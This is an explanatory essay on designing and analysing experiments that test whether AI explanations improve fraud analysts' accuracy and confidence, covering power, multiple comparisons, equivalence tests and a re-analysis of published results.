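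The third model also compares correct decisions with errors, and the explanation may have changed which decisions fall into each group. Suppose analysts with only the score get 70 of 100 payments right, with average confidence of 80% when they are right and 65% when they are wrong. With an explanation, they get ten more payments right, and their confidence on those ten stays at 60%. Average confidence falls to 77.5% for correct decisions and rises to 67.5% for errors, although no analyst has changed a confidence rating. When accuracy differs between arms, δ therefore only describes the results, and the same caution applies to the other measures of how well confidence tracks correctness.

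### More cases cannot replace more analysts

Suppose every analyst reviews the same payments once each, half with the score alone and half with the explanation, and the experimenter varies which half is which. Judd and colleagues give a formula for this design. With A analysts and C cases, it amounts to:

Standard error² = 4σ² / (A × C) + τ² / A + ω² / C

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single decision, about 40 percentage points when accuracy is 80%. The explanation's effect has a standard deviation of τ across analysts and ω across cases.

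In an invented example, the explanation raises accuracy by 5 points on average, with τ = 6 and ω = 10. About one analyst in five would do worse with the explanation than without it. The table shows the chance of detecting the average gain at the 0.05 level.

| Analysts | Payments per analyst | Total reviews | Standard error (points) | Chance of detecting the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 3.6 | 13% |
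| 3 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.5 | 14% |
| 10 | 600 | 6,000 | 2.2 | 53% |
| 20 | 300 | 6,000 | 1.8 | 75% |
| 40 | 150 | 6,000 | 1.6 | 85% |

Extra payments shrink the first and last parts of the formula, but with three analysts the middle part stays at 36 / 3 = 12, so the standard error never falls below 3.5 points. Three people also give a very poor estimate of how much analysts vary, so the test requires a result about 4.3 standard errors from zero, instead of the usual 2.

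The number of cases limits precision in the same way. With only eight payments, the standard error would stay above 3.5 points however many analysts took part. Judd and colleagues suggest giving different groups of participants different sets of cases. If the 40 analysts worked in four groups, each reviewing a different set of 150 payments, the standard error would fall from 1.6 to about 1.5 points without any extra reviews.

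Radiologists have long planned studies this way. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, use data from five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of scan. A new study would need six radiologists and 170 patients, or five radiologists and 213 patients, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in the area under the ROC curve. With three radiologists, even 2,000 patients would be too few. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for any conclusion about readers in general. A study with fewer should treat its readers as fixed, so its conclusions apply only to those people. The merchant's study, with three analysts, should have been analysed this way.

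Four readers is the minimum for generalising, but it does not guarantee that a study can detect a given effect. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* cites the recommendation to support its use of 17 readers and 500 cases. Only four of the 17 were consultants and only four were senior residents, so comparisons within either group would be much less certain than comparisons across all 17.

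Many experiments on explanations choose their sample size using a standard formula and a conventional "medium" effect. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) used this method to calculate a sample of 286 participants for a mixed logistic model. The inputs it lists include the desired power and the number of covariates, but not the number of decisions per person or the variation between cases. A conventional effect size also has no fixed meaning when each person makes many decisions. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, analysed an experiment in which a hint made people recognise words about 16 milliseconds faster. When they averaged each person's speed-up over all the words that person saw, the effect was 0.19 standard deviations of these averages with 20 words per person and 0.87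 with 420.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) is a better model. It planned for 250 clinicians with four cases each, based its power calculation on effects from earlier work, and checked that power stayed above 80% over a range of assumptions about how similar answers within a cluster would be. The smallest odds ratio it planned to detect was 1.8. For a right-or-wrong outcome, that would mean a rise from 80% to 88% correct, so a non-significant result would not rule out many useful effects.

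When the design is too complicated for the formula, the experimenter can simulate it by inventing data with the assumed effects, fitting the planned model, repeating this a thousand times and counting how often the result is significant. Brysbaert and Stevens found that the formula was too optimistic for their data. The values of τ and ω should come from a pilot if possible, but the experimenter should also try larger values, because a small pilot estimates them badly.

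### An audit of eight explanation methods

The experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues shows how these points affect a real result. It had 37 participants, five datasets and 3,735 reviews. The experimenters randomly assigned versions of the screen, and each participant could see several. The control version had the same layout and also showed the score, so the comparison measures the effect of adding an explanation to the score.

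The eight variants differ in what they substitute for a feature when the Shapley calculation removes it. For example, the "mean" variant uses the feature's average, "marginal" uses values from randomly chosen cases, and "conditional" uses values from cases similar to the one under review. Participants answered "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. The table gives odds ratios against the control, with standard errors in brackets, and p-values calculated from these figures.

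| Variant | Accuracy | Confidence | p-value for confidence | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.99 (0.19) | 1.58 (0.20) | 0.0003 | 0.002 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 (0.20) | 1.55 (0.20) | 0.0007 | 0.005 |
| Mean | 1.05 (0.21) | 1.49 (0.19) | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 (0.15) | 1.30 (0.16) | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Zero | 1.04 (0.20) | 1.20 (0.15) | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 (0.23) | 1.20 (0.16) | 0.17 | 0.58 |
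| Marginal | 0.76 (0.14) | 1.11 (0.14) | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Uniform | 0.84 (0.16) | 1.02 (0.13) | 0.88 | 0.88 |

None of the accuracy results is significant, but the data do not support the claim by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues that the choice of variant has "no meaningful impact on objective performance". The conditional variant has an accuracy odds ratio of 0.99, close to no effect, but its standard error is 0.19. On the logarithmic scale, the standard error is 0.19 / 0.99 = 0.192, so the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.68 to 1.44. If accuracy in the control was 80%, accuracy with the explanation could be anywhere from about 73% to 85%, and either extreme would matter a great deal to a merchant.

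The researchers count review time as part of objective performance, and their own figures show an effect on it. The median review took 16% longer with the zero variant than in the control (p < 0.001).

The abstract's claim that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence" is also too strong. All eight odds ratios are above 1, but the uniform variant's is only 1.02, and four of the eight are well short of significance. Their shared direction is weaker evidence than it appears, because all eight comparisons use the same control. If confidence in the control happened to be low, all eight odds ratios would be too high.

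The average of the eight effects supports the more modest claim that explanations probably raised confidence on average. If the control had about as many reviews as each variant, the average odds ratio for confidence is about 1.29, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 1.56. For accuracy, the average is 0.95, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.26. Starting from 80% accuracy, that interval runs from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 3.

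These intervals may be too narrow. The test sets contained only about 800 cases, so reviewers must have seen many of the same ones. The paper reports using mixed models, but doesn't specify which effects were random or whether the models allowed the effect of an explanation to vary between people.

The results provide very little evidence about professionals. If the five fraud analysts did an equal share of the work, they contributed about 500 reviews, or 56 for each version of the screen. The model's term for being a professional compares professionals with other participants overall. To test whether explanations affect professionals differently, the researchers would need an interaction between profession and explanation, and five people are too few to estimate it. For four of the five datasets, fewer than one reviewer in seven claimed any knowledge of the subject.

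Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also describe the pattern as a severe risk of automation bias, but higher confidence alone does not show that people made extra errors where the model was wrong. The researchers have released the data, so others could check for such errors.

### Correcting for eight comparisons

With eight independent tests at the 0.05 level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. This chance is somewhat lower when the tests share a control, but still far above 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 8 = 0.00625. Holm's method gives the same protection and loses less power. It multiplies the smallest p-value by eight, the next smallest by seven, and so on, and raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match.

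After Holm's correction, shown in the last column of the table, the conditional, counterfactual and mean variants still clearly raise confidence. The effect of the filtered conditional variant would be significant if tested alone, but is not significant after the correction. The effects of the first three variants would also remain significant under a Bonferroni correction for all 16 tests of accuracy and confidence.

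A correction cannot remove the exaggeration that comes from selecting the largest estimate. The conditional variant's estimate is the largest of eight, so chance probably inflated it, and the true odds ratio is likely to be below 1.58.

Correcting for multiple tests increases the sample size an experiment needs. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) lowered its significance threshold to 0.0125 because it tested several hypotheses, and calculated that it needed 244 participants across four groups. The same calculation with a threshold of 0.05 gives 180. A merchant with few analysts may therefore do better to test one explanation than eight.

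### When an effect is too small to matter

A p-value above 0.05 means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be just as compatible with a large one. To show that an effect is negligible, the experimenter first chooses the smallest effect size of interest, which is the smallest change that would matter in practice. The experimenter then runs an equivalence test, which uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss of that size or larger and one to rule out a gain of that size or larger. Both are significant at the 0.05 level when the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between that loss and that gain.

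Suppose the merchant decides that changes in accuracy of less than 3 points do not matter.

| 90% interval for the change in accuracy | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −1 to +2 points | Any effect is too small to matter |
| +0.5 to +2.5 points | An improvement, but too small to matter |
| −6 to +4 points | Inconclusive |
| +4 to +9 points | An improvement that matters |

The conditional variant belongs in the third row. From a starting value of 80%, its 90% interval runs from about 74% to 84%. The experiment would need roughly ten times as many reviews, and enough extra people to do them, to have a good chance of getting an interval within 3 points of zero.

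If the merchant has to show explanations, for example to meet a legal requirement, it only needs to know that they do no harm. A non-inferiority test checks this using only the lower limit. The conditional variant fails that test too, because the data are consistent with a loss of almost 6 points.

The choice of equivalence limits can decide the result. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) tested whether how much people value an explanation changes with the AI's error rate. The estimated change was 0.010, with a 90% interval from −0.011 to 0.030. This counts as equivalent to no change under the preregistered limits of ±0.05, but narrowly fails under limits of ±0.03 because the unrounded upper end of the interval is 0.0304.

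Anyone who chooses the limits after seeing the interval can make them wide enough to contain it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) therefore describes limits derived from the data as exclusion bounds, which show the effects a study has ruled out but not whether the rest are negligible. That is the fairest way to describe a published null result with no registered limits. If the control's accuracy was 80%, the conditional variant's data rule out changes in accuracy of more than about 6 points.

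Lukassen and colleagues used a Bayesian version of the same idea. They treated odds ratios between 0.84 and 1.20 as practically no effect, and required a 95% probability that the true value lay in that range. When they compared the full display, including the written explanation, with the plain data, the probability was 35%, so this null result is inconclusive by their own standard.

A merchant can use costs to set a limit for performance, but the limit may be too small to test. Suppose an explanation tool costs 50 cents per payment, including the time analysts spend reading. For 1,000 payments of 100 dollars each, the tool has to save 500 dollars to cover its cost, and it would do that if analysts caught two more of the 150 frauds. This would raise the true positive rate by 1.3 points, and the merchant would need about 22,000 frauds in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.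 A realistic experiment can rule out large gains and losses, but the merchant will have to decide whether to buy the tool without being sure that it covers its cost.

Confidence also needs a limit below which a change is too small to matter. With thousands of reviews, a rise of one percentage point may be highly statistically significant but make no practical difference. If the merchant rechecks decisions below 65% confidence, a sensible limit is the smallest shift that would noticeably change how many decisions are rechecked.

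### Significant for confidence, not for accuracy

The conditional, counterfactual and mean variants significantly raised confidence but did not significantly raise accuracy. Nobody has yet tested whether they affected confidence more than accuracy. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* warns against inferring a difference between two effects because only one is significant, since effects of almost the same size may have p-values just below and just above 0.05.

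The mistake is widespread. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that studies asking whether a treatment works differently in males and females tested the difference only 29% of the time. Most of the others checked which sex had a p-value below 0.05. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* describes a famous example in which the hormone oxytocin significantly affected how much money people handed over in a game of trust, but not in a game of chance. The researchers concluded that oxytocin acts specifically on trust, but they hadn't tested whether the two effects differed.

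The published figures allow a rough test for the explanation variants. The conditional variant's log odds ratio is 0.457 for confidence and −0.010 for accuracy. The difference is 0.467, with a standard error of √(0.127² + 0.192²) = 0.230 if the errors in the two estimates are uncorrelated.

| Variant | Difference in log odds ratios | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
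| Counterfactual | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Mean | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Only the conditional variant passes, and it would fail after a correction for eight comparisons. The two estimates come from the same reviews, so their errors are probably related, and the true standard errors could be smaller. Researchers could calculate the standard errors by repeatedly resampling participants and cases from the released data and recalculating both effects each time.

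Much of the contrast between the two outcomes comes from differences in precision. The standard errors are about 0.13 for confidence and 0.19 for accuracy, so an odds ratio has to exceed 1.28 to be significant for confidence but 1.46 for accuracy. An explanation that multiplied both odds by 1.4 would therefore be significant for confidence but not for accuracy. Such differences are common because a three-level rating carries more information than a right-or-wrong decision.

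The comparison also depends on the scale. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, but would raise the share of "strong" ratings from 40% to 50%, which is almost twice as large a change in percentage points. Neither odds ratios nor percentage points are the correct scale for comparing accuracy with a three-level rating, because a step from "moderate" to "strong" has no equivalent in correct decisions. Even the rough test above therefore rests on an arbitrary choice of scale.

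Scale also affects the interaction in the third model. Suppose analysts rate 80% of their correct decisions and 40% of their errors as "strong", and an explanation multiplies the odds of that rating by 1.5 for both. In percentage points, confidence rises more for errors (10 points) than for correct decisions (6 points), partly because correct decisions have less room to rise. The ordinal model shows no interaction, because the odds change by the same factor. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* recommends interpreting an interaction only if it is larger than the smallest main effect, since a change of scale could produce a smaller interaction. This objection does not apply if confidence rises for errors and falls for correct decisions.

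Asking analysts for a probability solves most of the problem, because confidence and accuracy are then both in percentage points. For each decision, the experimenter takes the stated confidence, subtracts 100 if the decision was correct and nothing if it was wrong, and uses the result as the outcome in a linear mixed model. The model then estimates the explanation's effect on overconfidence, with a standard error that accounts for the correlation between confidence and accuracy.

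Suppose an explanation raises confidence by 6 points, with a standard error of 1.5, and accuracy by 2 points, with a standard error of 3. The effect on confidence is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the effect on accuracy is not (p = 0.50). Overconfidence, measured as confidence minus accuracy, rises by 4 points, with a standard error of about 3.4 if the errors are unrelated (p = 0.23). The 95% interval runs from −3 to 11 points, so the explanation may have made analysts much more overconfident, or their extra confidence may have been fully justified.
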